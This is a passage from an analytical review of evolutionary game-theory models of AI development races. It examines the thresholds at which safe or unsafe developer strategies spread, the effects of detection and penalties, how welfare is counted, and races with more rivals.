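Detection fails to prevent UNSAFE development for much the same reason as retaliation does. An UNSAFE developer that is caught loses market income but not the prize. Raising the detection probability from 0 to 1 lowers the exact selection threshold only from 0.775 to 0.760.

In a variant in *To Regulate or Not*, a developer caught ignoring safety loses its share of the market income in later rounds as well as the current one. This longer penalty leaves the short-race results exactly the same, because it does not affect anyone's chance of winning the prize.

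Now suppose that UNSAFE development is never detected but becomes slightly slower, with s falling from 1.5 to 1.4. The selection threshold drops to 0.759, so this small loss of speed discourages shortcuts slightly more than certain detection in every round does. If UNSAFE developers became slower than SAFE ones, they would lose the prize altogether. Han and colleagues therefore argue that in a short race only the developers' speeds relative to the setback risk matter, and that controlling speed is the way to a beneficial outcome.

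However, slowing UNSAFE work slightly can also do harm. At a setback risk of 0.3 and s = 1.5, each developer in an all-unsafe population earns 53.9, more than the 51 each would earn in an all-safe one. With s = 1.4, each earns 50.4, less than in the all-safe population, but AU still spreads. The slowdown has moved the race from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone.

### Where restraint raises welfare

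The modellers conclude that restraining UNSAFE work raises social welfare, meaning the average payoff in the population, only in the dilemma zone. With the worked example's values and a setback risk of 0.6, developers earn an average of 30.8 when all are UNSAFE, and a rule that made everyone SAFE would raise that average by 20.2. The gain grows with the risk. At a risk of 0.77, just below the selection threshold, UNSAFE developers earn 17.7 each, about a third of what they would earn if everyone were SAFE.

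In the innovation zone, the same rule would lower welfare. At a risk of 0.1, it would reduce the average payoff from 69.3 to 51. If UNSAFE development were three times as fast as SAFE development, the payoff would fall from 136.8 to 51. In the model, welfare is highest in races of this kind, with low risk and high speed. Han and colleagues' work on voluntary commitments starts from the danger of punishing such risk-taking.

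*To Regulate or Not* states that regulating UNSAFE behaviour would have no effect in the compliance zone, because developers there already choose to be SAFE. The one exception it allows is that encouragement may be useful while developers are exploring and do not yet copy the most successful strategies closely enough.

That exception seems too narrow. Close copying keeps an all-unsafe industry unsafe, since a lone SAFE developer does worse than everyone around it and nobody copies it. At a setback risk of 0.9, developers in such an industry earn 7.7 each when they could earn 51. A rule that raised the SAFE share above 17% would be enough to start the change, and imitation would then complete it.

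## What changes when the prize is far away?

A race is long when the prize divided by the number of rounds it takes to win (B/W) is far smaller than the market income from each round (b). Developers then earn most of their money from what they sell during the race. A company that sells driver-assistance systems while it works on a driverless car may be in such a race.

The standard example of a long race keeps the prize at 10,000 and raises W from 100 to 1,000,000. Two SAFE developers then share a market income of 4 million over the whole race, which is 400 times the prize. With W = 100, they share only 400, which is 1/25 of the prize.

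In a race this long, the prize adds at most 0.015 per round to anyone's payoff, so we can leave it out. With the other values from the worked example and no detection, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| AU | 2.4 × (1 − p_r) | 2 × (1 − p_r) | 2 × (1 − p_r) |
| CS | 1 | 2 | 1 |

AU still finishes first against AS and CS, but winning adds almost nothing to its payoff. Payoffs depend mainly on market income, the cost of precautions and the setback risk.

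### When an all-safe population earns more

Without the prize, an all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one if

π_SS > (1 − p_r) × π_UU.

Putting in the one-round payoffs, b/2 − c and (1 − p_fo²) × b/2, gives the collective threshold for a long race:

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

If nobody detects UNSAFE work, this simplifies to p_r > 2c/b. Each developer earns b/2 from the market and a SAFE one spends c on precautions, so 2c/b is the share of income spent on precautions. Precautions are worth their cost when the setback risk is larger than that share. In the example the share is one half, so the threshold is 0.50. The range of risks worth taking looks wide because precautions are this expensive. If they cost 0.1 per round instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.05.

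When the prize is far away, the collective threshold no longer depends on the speed of UNSAFE development, which alone determines it in a short race. An all-unsafe population reaches the prize sooner, but its market in any round is no larger than an all-safe population's.

### When safe strategies spread

We can find the selection thresholds by comparing the sums that define risk dominance. AS is risk-dominant over AU if

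π_SS + π_SU > (1 − p_r) × (π_US + π_UU),

which means

p_r > 1 − (π_SS + π_SU) / (π_US + π_UU).

With no detection this becomes

p_r > (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s)),

or 0.64 in the example. Cimpeanu and colleagues use this last formula for every level of detection, although it holds only when there is none, and they print both it and the collective condition with the inequality sign reversed.

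For CS, the calculation is shorter. After the first round, both a CS developer and its AU rival are UNSAFE, and one round in a million hardly counts. CS is therefore risk-dominant over AU if

π_SS + π_UU > (1 − p_r) × 2π_UU,

which gives

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c) / (2b(1 − p_fo²)).

This is exactly half of the collective threshold, at any level of detection. In the example it is 0.25.

In a long race, speed (s) affects the AS threshold because a faster rival takes a larger share of the market in every round. Without detection, this threshold rises from 0.54 at s = 1.1 to 0.80 at s = 3. The formulas for the collective and CS thresholds do not contain s, so the claim in *To Regulate or Not* that speed does not influence the zones in a long race is correct for those two thresholds but not for AS.

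### From a short race to a long one

The next table shows how the three thresholds change as the race gets longer. The figures are calculated from the published payoff matrix, including the prize, with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection.

| Average rounds for a SAFE developer (W) | SAFE is collectively better above p_r = | CS spreads above p_r = | AS spreads above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
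| 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

In the short race, the dilemma zone between CS and AU covers setback risks from 0.34 to 0.77. As W grows, the collective threshold rises slowly and the CS threshold falls quickly, until they cross near W = 9,100 at a risk of 0.45. In a race of that length, whichever of CS and AU spreads also gives the population the higher payoff, at any level of risk. In longer races, the dilemma reverses. With W = 1,000,000 and a risk between 0.25 and 0.50, CS spreads although an all-unsafe population would earn more.

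The formulas depend only on the ratio of the prize to the number of rounds, W, so doubling the prize would double the W at which the lines cross. At the crossing point, the prize equals about 27% of the market income that two SAFE developers share over the race. A round has no fixed length, so this percentage is easier to picture than the 9,100 rounds at which the lines cross.

The effect of W depends on the risk of a setback. At a risk of 0.6, the race leaves the dilemma zone when W reaches about 2,900, and CS then prevails over AU, which benefits everyone. At a risk of 0.4, AU spreads up to W = 2,500, although the population would do better playing SAFE. Between 2,500 and about 14,000, AU still spreads and is also the better outcome. Above that, CS spreads, although the population would do better playing UNSAFE.

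*To Regulate or Not* concludes from this reversal that improving social welfare in some long races requires promoting risk-taking rather than compliance with safety rules. In the preprint, the change comes at about 10,000 development steps, close to the crossing point in the table.

The amounts at stake per round are small compared with those in a short race. At a risk of 0.4 and with no detection, each developer earns 1 in an all-safe population and 1.2 in an all-unsafe one. At a risk of 0.25, where the reversed dilemma reduces payoffs most, each earns 1 and 1.5 respectively.

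### What the simulations found

The modellers calculated long-run shares for a population of 100 developers with W = 1,000,000, a setback risk of 0.4 and β = 0.1.

| Detection probability | AU | AS | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 51% | 49% |

With a detection probability of 0.1, the collective threshold is 0.49, so this population is in the reversed dilemma. It plays SAFE about 87% of the time, counting both AS and CS, although it would earn more if everyone played AU.

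AU keeps a share of 13% because the three strategies replace each other in a cycle. Without AU developers, AS and CS behave identically, so chance alone can turn a CS population into an AS one, which is more vulnerable to AU. A single AU developer takes over an AS population with probability 0.03, three times the benchmark of 1/Z, but a CS population with probability only 0.003. Once everyone is AU, a single CS developer takes over with probability 0.06, and the cycle can begin again.

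None of these probabilities is large, because the same β produces much weaker selection here than in a short race. Payoffs in a long race differ by about 1 per round instead of 50 or 100. With β = 0.1, a developer has a 0.52 probability of copying a rival who earns 1 more, which is only slightly higher than its probability of copying one who earns the same. The shares in the table therefore depend a good deal on chance. When the modellers raised β to 1, behaviour followed the calculated thresholds more closely.

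The method also obscures a way the population could escape the reversed dilemma. At risks below the collective threshold, AU and CS each do better than the other when rare. With no detection and a risk of 0.4, a lone AU developer among CS developers earns 1.2 while the others earn 1, and a lone CS developer among AU developers earns 2 while the others earn 1.2. The two strategies balance when 20% of developers are AU and 80% are CS. Everyone then earns 1.2, the same as in an all-unsafe population.

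The long-run shares leave out such mixtures because they are calculated on the assumption that one strategy takes over completely before the next newcomer appears. Wu and colleagues found that in this type of game, mutations may have to be extraordinarily rare for that assumption to hold. Chance can remove one of the two strategies in a small population with nearly random copying, but the mixture might last in a large industry where firms reliably copy more successful ones.

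### CS copies the shortcuts but not the risk

The reversal in the table comes from CS, and much of CS's success comes from one entry in the payoff matrix. CS takes almost the same shortcuts as an AU rival and earns 2 per round against it, but the matrix applies the setback risk only to the rival.

In a short race this exemption hardly matters, because the loser has little income to lose. It matters more in a long race, where market income is nearly all of the payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues, who study only AS and AU, likewise expect conditional strategies to have little or no effect in a short race and a real effect in a long one.

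The text and the matrix of *To Regulate or Not* are slightly inconsistent on this point. The text makes a participant's setback risk proportional to how often that participant ignores safety, which would give CS almost the full p_r. Later papers, including the one by Han and colleagues on incentives, base the risk on the winning team's shortcuts, so CS avoids it by losing to AU. In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han made it an explicit rule that only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

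The winner's rule may suit a danger that arises only when somebody completes the technology. It is hard to defend for a long race, because developers sell products during most of it. If two firms sell driver-assistance systems with the same untested software, a fatal defect would ruin either firm, whichever is ahead.

Suppose, then, that CS bears the risk in proportion to its UNSAFE rounds. Its payoff against AU becomes (1 − p_r) × π_UU, and it is risk-dominant if

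π_SS + (1 − p_r) × π_UU > (1 − p_r) × 2π_UU.

Subtracting (1 − p_r) × π_UU from both sides leaves

π_SS > (1 − p_r) × π_UU,

which is the condition for an all-safe population to earn more. The CS threshold rises to the collective one, and the reversed dilemma between CS and AU disappears at every level of detection. (*To Regulate or Not* arrives at the same formula for a variant in which rivals share the damage from a setback.)

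At a risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, repeating the modellers' calculation with CS bearing its own risk raises AU's long-run share from 13% to about 73%. CS falls to 20% and AS to 7%. UNSAFE behaviour now spreads where it also gives the population a higher payoff, so nobody needs to promote it.

Copying the rival still helps after this correction. Without detection, AS needs a risk above 0.64 to prevail over AU, which leaves an ordinary dilemma between 0.50 and 0.64. A CS developer that bears its own risk prevails from 0.50 upwards, which removes that dilemma. Retaliation works here because an AU developer gains an advantage over CS for only one round and can no longer turn it into a valuable prize. The further drop in the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 comes entirely from the exemption.

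### How detection can reverse the dilemma

In a short race, detection does little harm to an UNSAFE developer, since it keeps its progress and collects the prize. In a long race, a detected developer loses the round's market income, which is nearly everything it could gain from that round. The thresholds for W = 1,000,000 therefore change a great deal with p_fo. The table uses the published matrix, so CS is again exempt from the setback risk.

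| Detection probability (p_fo) | SAFE is collectively better above p_r = | CS spreads above p_r = | AS spreads above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detection helps AS far more than CS. When customers catch an AU developer taking the shortcut, an AS rival gets the whole market for that round, but a CS rival may be caught too because it has copied the shortcut. AS does better than CS against AU once the detection probability, p_fo, exceeds about 0.38. In the simulation with p_fo = 0.9, AS earns 2.76 against AU and CS earns 0.38, so AS replaces AU more easily and ends up slightly ahead of CS.

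The AS threshold also falls faster than the collective one, and the two meet at a detection probability of about 0.18. Below that probability, a population with only AS and AU has the ordinary dilemma, in which AU spreads at a range of risk levels where SAFE would give a higher payoff. Above it, the dilemma is reversed, and this time the result does not depend on how the model treats CS.

Cimpeanu and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback risk of 0.1. One developer's payoffs are then:

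| The developer's strategy | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 | 2.04 |
| AU | 0.86 | 1.15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being SAFE is the equivalent of defecting. Each developer earns more by being SAFE, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were UNSAFE (1.15 each instead of 1).

Detection mostly moves income from one developer to the other. If customers find out about only one of two UNSAFE developers, its rival collects the whole b, and their combined income stays the same. The pair loses that income only when customers find out about both in the same round, which happens with probability p_fo², or 0.36 here. So a developer that switches to SAFE gains mainly at its rival's expense. Once both have switched, neither can win customers from the other, and both still pay for precautions.

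As detection becomes more likely, the range of setback risks that produces this reversed dilemma widens and then disappears. It is widest at a detection probability (p_fo) just below 0.5, where it covers all risks up to about 0.35. Once p_fo exceeds 0.71, two UNSAFE developers lose so many rounds that they earn less than two SAFE ones even with no setback risk. SAFE then serves both private and collective interests.

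### When the penalty outlasts the round

So far, a developer caught by customers in one round can sell again in the next. *To Regulate or Not* also considers a longer penalty, under which the developer loses its market income in some later rounds too. This penalty made no difference in a short race. But if it covers a large part of the race, the outcome approaches what it would be if detection were certain in every round, as long as there is some chance of detection.

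In a long race, even a low detection probability is enough to catch almost every developer that is always UNSAFE (AU), because it can be detected in any round. With p_fo = 0.1, it has only a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed for 50 rounds, a tiny fraction of a million-round race. Once detected, it has no customers for a long time. As the race length grows without limit, AU's market earnings per round fall to zero against any rival, while AS earns b − c, or 3 per round, against AU. SAFE then spreads at every level of risk.

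A regulator who can inspect only rarely could thus get the same compliance by making penalties last longer, for example by suspending a licence for years instead of weeks.

When the risk of a setback is low, compliance lowers developers' payoffs. At a setback risk of 0.1, developers in an all-unsafe population earn 1.8 each if nobody detects them. If detection is certain, or the penalty lasts for most of the race, they switch to SAFE and earn 1. SAFE is then collectively better only because the penalty has removed the income from UNSAFE work.

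### The case for promoting risk-taking

The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* finds the reversed dilemma in two areas. The first combines a moderate setback risk with a low detection probability, as in the simulation with 70% CS. This area disappears if CS bears its own risk instead of being exempt. The second combines a low setback risk with a moderate detection probability, as in the example from Cimpeanu and colleagues. AS produces this area without CS, so the claim that risk-taking may need promotion still holds there.

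In that second area, the modellers recommend less monitoring. With a setback risk of 0.1, lowering the detection probability from 0.6 to 0.1 would let AU spread and raise the average payoff from 1 to 1.78. They do not recommend this everywhere, since at high setback risks, social welfare in their simulations was greatest at an intermediate detection probability.

This advice also depends on the model's assumption that the setback risk does not build up over the rounds. The assumption fits a single hidden flaw, such as a mistake in the basic design of a driverless car that is either there or not, but it fits badly if the firm releases an untested update every month and each one could cause a crash. Then a longer race gives shortcuts more chances to go wrong, and the argument for encouraging them weakens as W grows.

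## How does the conflict between private and collective interest depend on what is counted?

The collective threshold depends on whose gains and losses we add up, and over what period. Han and his co-authors add up the developers' payoffs per round. Other ways of counting can remove the innovation zone from a short race, or remove most of the case for promoting risk-taking in a long one, without changing what the developers do.

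### Whose welfare the model measures

Social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers alone. If a firm sells an untested drug, for example, this measure includes what the firm earns or loses from it, but not the benefit or harm to patients.

The modellers often describe their results in broader terms. The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* starts from the principle that AI development should at least benefit developers and interested users, but compares only developers' payoffs. In their work on incentives, Han and colleagues describe fast, unsafe development as "more beneficial for the whole population" when the risk is low. In The Conversation, they warn that regulation could reduce the benefits of AI to humanity. These statements are true of the public only if the public gains when developers do.

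It is standard to call a population's average payoff "social welfare". *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) also does so in an evolutionary model of people who can use AI in joint work. The players in that model produce the work and benefit from it. But the players in an innovation race are firms or research teams, so their average payoff leaves out nearly everyone who will live with the technology.

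Han and colleagues defend this narrow focus in their work on incentives, arguing that climate change threatens everyone together, whereas the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) also contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose owners are less exposed to accidental catastrophes from their own arsenals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues instead that powerful AI endangers everyone, whoever develops it.

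Which view is right must depend on the technology. But the defence mentions users as well as developers, and users have no payoff in the model. Even if the danger affects only developers and users, the average payoff leaves out many of the people at risk.

### How much is at stake

The two kinds of dilemma differ in size even if we count only developers. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.6, UNSAFE behaviour spreads, so developers get 30.8 per round instead of 51, a loss of 40%.

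In the reversed dilemma of the long race, at a risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, SAFE behaviour spreads and developers get about 1.0 instead of 1.2, a loss of about 16%.

Per round, the loss is roughly a hundred times as large in the short race as in the long one. Over a whole SAFE race, the long race has the larger loss, about 188,000 per developer compared with 2,000 in the short race, because it has 10,000 times as many rounds. A regulator with a fixed yearly budget would care about the loss per round, and an investor who stays for the whole race might care about the total.

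### Counting harm to the public

Han and colleagues do not put a price on harm to outsiders, but we can add one to their payoff matrix. Suppose a setback costs the public an amount h, expressed per developer and per round so that we can compare it with the payoffs. Let x stand for B/(2W), a SAFE developer's share of the prize per round. Without the small one-round payoffs, an all-safe population in a short race is now better for developers and public together if

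x > (1 − p_r) × sx − p_r × h,

which gives a new collective threshold:

p_r > (s − 1)x / (sx + h).

If h is 0, this equals the old threshold, 1 − 1/s. The next table shows how quickly the threshold falls as h rises when s is 1.5. One setback does h of harm to the public for each of the 67 rounds of an unsafe race, so the first column gives the total harm as a multiple of the prize.

| Cost of one setback to the public | h | SAFE is collectively better above p_r = |
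|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.33 |
| One third of the prize | x | 0.20 |
| The whole prize | 3x | 0.11 |
| 3.3 times the prize | 10x | 0.04 |
| 100 times the prize | 300x | 0.002 |

The selection threshold stays at 0.78 in every row because developers copy whoever earns more, and the harm does not reduce anyone's earnings. With h = 10x, the dilemma zone therefore covers risks from 0.04 to 0.78, and the innovation zone almost disappears.

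This changes the advice for low-risk races. At a setback risk of 0.1, a rule that made everyone SAFE would lower each developer's payoff by 18.3 per round. But if h, the public's loss from a setback, is 500 (10x), the rule would also spare the public an average loss of 50 per developer per round, raising welfare by almost 32. At this risk, the rule breaks even when h is 183, or about 1.2 times the prize. A faulty drug taken by many patients could easily do that much damage, but failed marketing software probably would not.

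In a long race, the collective threshold becomes

p_r > (π_UU − π_SS) / (π_UU + h).

Here h can also include the loss to customers who valued a product above its price and can no longer buy it. If the public loses as much from a setback as the developer does, h equals π_UU and the threshold halves, from 0.50 to 0.25 when there is no detection.

That is exactly the risk at which CS begins to spread in the published model. The reversed dilemma between CS and AU then disappears, even if we keep the exemption that lets CS take shortcuts without a setback risk. The same happens at every level of detection, because the selection threshold for CS is always half the original collective threshold.

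The reversed dilemma between AS and AU is only slightly more robust. In the example with a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback risk of 0.1, two AU developers earn 1.15 each and two AS developers earn 1 each. A setback reduces an AU developer's payoff by 1.28 per round. If it also does more than about 1.5 in harm to the public, the all-safe population is better and there is no longer a reason to encourage shortcuts.

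### Counting benefits to the public

Outsiders can also gain from a race that ends sooner. If a vaccine arrives a year earlier, it saves more lives, and its price may reflect only a small part of that benefit.

Suppose completed technologies are worth g to the public, again per developer and per round, when everyone is SAFE. An all-unsafe population completes them s times as often, so the benefit rises to sg. A developer's setback reduces this benefit only if it makes the public lose the technology.

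If it does, for instance because a regulator withdraws the drug for good, the short-race threshold becomes

p_r > (s − 1)(x + g) / (s(x + g) + h).

With h = 10x and g = 9x, the threshold is 0.20. The public benefit brings it back up from 0.04 but can never raise it above the original 0.33, because a setback destroys the public's gain along with the developer's.

A setback may also ruin the firm and leave the technology intact. Another company could buy the formula, correct the fault and go on selling the drug. The threshold is then

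p_r > (s − 1)(x + g) / (sx + h),

or 0.43 with the same numbers. Unsafe development is now collectively better over a wider range of risks than when we counted only developers. This happens whenever g is more than two thirds of h, if s is 1.5.

Counting the public therefore does not always favour precautions. Han, Santos and colleagues write in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that regulation of a short race must balance the desirable speed of innovation against "the risk of its negative externalities", meaning harm to outsiders. Their payoffs include the speed but not those externalities. Choosing a threshold requires estimates of g and h, which may be little more than guesses for a new technology.

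### One race or many

The payoffs so far are averages per round, which reward two UNSAFE developers for splitting the same prize sooner than two SAFE ones would. This makes sense if developers can start a similar race as soon as the first one ends. If there is only one prize, the average includes payoffs from later races that never take place.

To count a single race, we multiply each entry in the payoff matrix by the number of rounds that the race lasts. Two AS developers in the short race earn

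B/2 + W × π_SS,

or 5,100 each. Two AU developers earn

(1 − p_r) × (B/2 + (W/s) × π_UU),

or 5,133 × (1 − p_r). Apart from a small difference in market income, the two populations compete for the same amount, and only the unsafe one risks losing it. SAFE is collectively better at practically any risk above zero, so the innovation zone disappears.

The selection threshold changes less. AU keeps the threefold advantage that comes from how the prize is divided, but the extra factor of s is gone. AS and CS spread if

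1 > (1 − p_r) × 3,

or p_r > 2/3, whatever the speed of unsafe development. The dilemma zone now runs from 0 to 0.67.

The table below compares the two ways of counting, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection. It uses the approximations for very short and very long races, and CS is exempt from the setback risk, as in the published matrix.

| Threshold | Payoff per round | Total for one race |
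|---|---|---|
| Short race: SAFE is collectively better above p_r = | 0.33 | 0 |
| Short race: AS and CS spread above p_r = | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Long race: SAFE is collectively better above p_r = | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Long race: CS spreads above p_r = | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Long race: AS spreads above p_r = | 0.64 | 0.52 |

In the long race, total earnings favour precautions because market income stops when a developer finishes. UNSAFE developers finish after about 667,000 rounds, a third sooner than if they had been SAFE. With a prize of only 10,000, developers would earn the most by never finishing. At a risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, two SAFE developers earn about 1,005,000 each and two UNSAFE developers about 795,000 each, although the UNSAFE developers earn more per round.

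A market worth millions seems unlikely to close because somebody completed a technology worth 10,000. The average per round therefore seems the better measure for most long races, since it assumes that developers will find something similar to sell afterwards. If the market does end with the race, most of the reversed dilemma between AS and AU also disappears, leaving a small area with detection probabilities between about 0.32 and 0.5 and setback risks below 0.17.

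For a short race, the choice of what to count depends on how valuable time is. A company that develops one app after another can start the next as soon as it finishes the last, so the average per round is a good measure for it. Two firms competing for the only patent on a particular drug are closer to the single race. They still gain something from speed, because money is worth more now than later and a patent usually runs from the date of filing, so an earlier launch means more years of protected sales.

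A discount rate lets us place a race between these two extremes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop with precautions and 6.7 years without. If the firms discount future income by 5% a year, a prize that arrives after ten years is worth 85% as much as the same prize after 6.7 years. The collective threshold is then 1 − 0.85, or 0.15, and the selection threshold is 1 − 0.85/3, or 0.72. For the collective threshold to reach the published 0.33, the firms would have to discount at about 13% a year. If the project instead took two years with precautions and eight months less without, the rate would have to be about 84%.

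For a single prize, the published model makes the innovation zone too wide unless time is very valuable. The evolutionary method does not cause this error, and a regulator can correct it by asking what the developers would do with the time they save.

The recent experiments measure payoffs over a single race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the two-player game of Fernández Domingos and Han, a company's payoff is its income from all rounds plus any prize, and a setback wipes out the whole sum. This makes the collective threshold in that game low, about 0.13, because two unsafe players share the same prize as two safe ones and save only the cost of precautions. Conclusions about behaviour that rest on comparing those experiments with the baseline model need to allow for this difference.

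### When a setback also hits the rival

The preprint of *To Regulate or Not* tests one wider kind of harm, in which a setback also hurts the SAFE rival of the developer who caused it. The UNSAFE developer loses everything, as before, and the rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff. The risk is personal when γ = 0, and the rival also loses everything when γ = 1. An AS developer's payoff against AU becomes (1 − p_r × γ) × π_SU.

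In a short race, raising γ from 0 to 1 changes almost nothing, because a SAFE developer that has lost the race has very little payoff left to lose. At a setback risk of 0.6, its payoff against AU falls from 0.6 to 0.24, while the AU developer earns 61. The exact selection threshold for AS rises only from 0.775 to 0.777.

In a long race, the SAFE developer has its market income to lose, and the thresholds rise. With no detection they are:

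| Share of its payoff that the rival loses (γ) | CS spreads above p_r = | AS spreads above p_r = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The more damage UNSAFE developers do to others, the more easily UNSAFE behaviour spreads. This is because a careful developer that will suffer from its rival's accidents anyway gains less by avoiding its own.

The reported finding that shared damage enlarges the innovation zone and shrinks the dilemma zone is correct for CS, whose threshold rises until it meets the collective threshold at 0.50. For AS, however, shared damage widens the ordinary dilemma, in which AU spreads although SAFE would be better, from risks of 0.50–0.64 to 0.50–0.74.

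The collective threshold does not depend on γ. It compares an all-SAFE population with an all-UNSAFE one, and no SAFE developer faces an UNSAFE rival in either. The damage that shortcuts do to careful firms therefore affects which strategy spreads, but it is not counted as a harm when the two populations are compared.

The variant also leaves the payoff of two AU developers unchanged, as though a race could have only one disaster however many developers cut corners. Suppose instead that each has its own disaster with probability p_r, and that either disaster ruins both. Each then keeps its gains with probability (1 − p_r)², and an all-safe population in a short race earns more if

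p_r > 1 − 1/√s.

With s = 1.5, that is 0.18 instead of 0.33. The selection threshold also falls, to 0.71, because AU now does worse against itself. In a long race with no detection, the collective threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.29.

The claim in the preprint's abstract that the results hold under collective setbacks is correct for the variant the modellers tested, and holds more firmly in a short race than in a long one. Although the preprint mentions that society as a whole might suffer, the claim does not extend to harm outside the race, because γ applies only to rivals.

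### When everyone may fail

Most new technologies can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. A drug may not work, however carefully the firm tests it. If this risk is the same for everyone, it does not change the thresholds, because it reduces every payoff in the same proportion.

Project failures weaken imitation because they shrink payoff differences, which has the same effect as lowering β. If nine projects in ten fail anyway, a population with β = 0.1 behaves like one with β = 0.01 and no such failures. This matters little in a short race, where the zones are the same at both values of β.

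General failure matters more once we count the public. Shortcuts in a clinical trial can injure volunteers even if the drug would never have worked. If h is 10x and does not depend on whether the project would have succeeded, a general failure risk of 0.9 lowers the short-race collective threshold from 0.04 to 0.005. That risk cuts the expected gains from speed to a tenth but leaves the expected harm unchanged.

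### How the modellers' own view has widened

The modellers themselves have strong reservations about this way of counting. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which Han and Lenaerts wrote with five others, describes existing models of AI development as incomplete because they neglect its social context. It asks how users' trust affects risky races and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

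In a small extension of the baseline model, buyers know when the winner skipped precautions, and their distrust halves the value of its prize. In a short race with s = 1.5, this lowers the selection threshold from 0.78 to 0.56, so SAFE developers prevail more often. The collective threshold drops to 0, since two UNSAFE developers now earn less than two SAFE ones even if nothing goes wrong. In this extension, distrust makes safe behaviour more common but widens the dilemma zone, because rushing no longer benefits developers as a group at any level of risk.

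Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, also count the cost of changing people's behaviour. They define welfare as the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends on rewards or punishments. In their simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, the policy that produced the most cooperation often did not produce the most welfare. When punishment cost the institution a third of what it took from the offender, welfare was highest with about 80% of players cooperating. They name technology safety among the areas that modellers should re-examine this way. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) likewise argue that research on incentives has often overlooked welfare.

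Whether a rule is worthwhile in a long race could depend on the cost of enforcing it. At a setback risk of 0.6 and with no detection, making everyone SAFE raises the average payoff per round by 20.2 in the short race but by only 0.2 in the long one. If enforcement costs each developer 1 per round, the same as the precautions themselves, that cost is about a twentieth of the gain in the short race and five times the gain in the long one.

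Han, Duong and Perc also point out that the same total can be more or less fair depending on who receives it. They mention the concentration of power in a few large technology companies and proposals such as the Windfall Clause, under which AI developers would share extraordinary profits.

In the baseline model's short race, for example, two AU developers earn 30.8 each at a risk of 0.6. If one of them switches to AS, the average for the pair is still 30.8, but the AU developer now expects 61 and the AS developer 0.6.

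## Do the results hold with more rivals, unequal rivals or other models of racing?

So far, each race has had two developers with the same resources and the same chance of meeting any rival. Most industries have more than two firms, and some firms are far larger than others. *To Regulate or Not* extends the baseline model to any number of teams, and Cimpeanu and colleagues give some developers many more rivals than others. Economists and political scientists have also modelled races in which developers don't copy each other, which helps to show whether the length of a race matters in itself or only because of the evolutionary method.

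### More rivals in a short race

In a race between N teams, the UNSAFE teams all finish together, ahead of every SAFE team, and share the prize. If m teams are UNSAFE, each earns (1 − p_r) × sB/(mW) per round, leaving out the small one-round payoffs. A SAFE team earns B/(NW) per round if all its rivals are also SAFE, and otherwise gets nothing from the prize.

To find the risk-dominant strategy, we now add up each strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of teams. For AU, the sum is (1 − p_r) × H_N × sB/W, where H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. AS wins a share of the prize in only one of the mixes, so it is risk-dominant if

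B/(NW) > (1 − p_r) × H_N × sB/W,

which gives the selection threshold

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

With two teams, N × H_N is 3, as before. CS has the same threshold. The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because N teams split the prize equally whether they are all SAFE or all UNSAFE.

The next table gives the thresholds for s = 1.5. The third column gives the risk above which a lone UNSAFE team earns less than its SAFE rivals. This risk is 1 − 1/(Ns), calculated from the same payoffs.

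| Teams in the race (N) | SAFE is collectively better above p_r = | A lone UNSAFE team earns less above p_r = | AS and CS spread above p_r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The dilemma zone grows because a single UNSAFE team can take the prize from all the SAFE ones. If half the developers in a population are SAFE, the chance that a SAFE developer meets only SAFE rivals is one in two in a race of two, one in 16 in a race of five and one in 512 in a race of ten. CS does no better, because one AU team makes all the CS teams switch to UNSAFE, but only from the second round on, which is too late for them to win.

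Safe development is also harder to establish when more teams race. At a setback risk of 0.9, SAFE developers must make up about 87% of the population in five-team races before they earn more than UNSAFE ones, compared with 17% in two-team races.

The compliance zone shrinks as the number of teams grows. *To Regulate or Not* describes it as disappearing, which is not strictly true, but with ten teams it covers only risks above 0.98, and few shortcuts are that dangerous.

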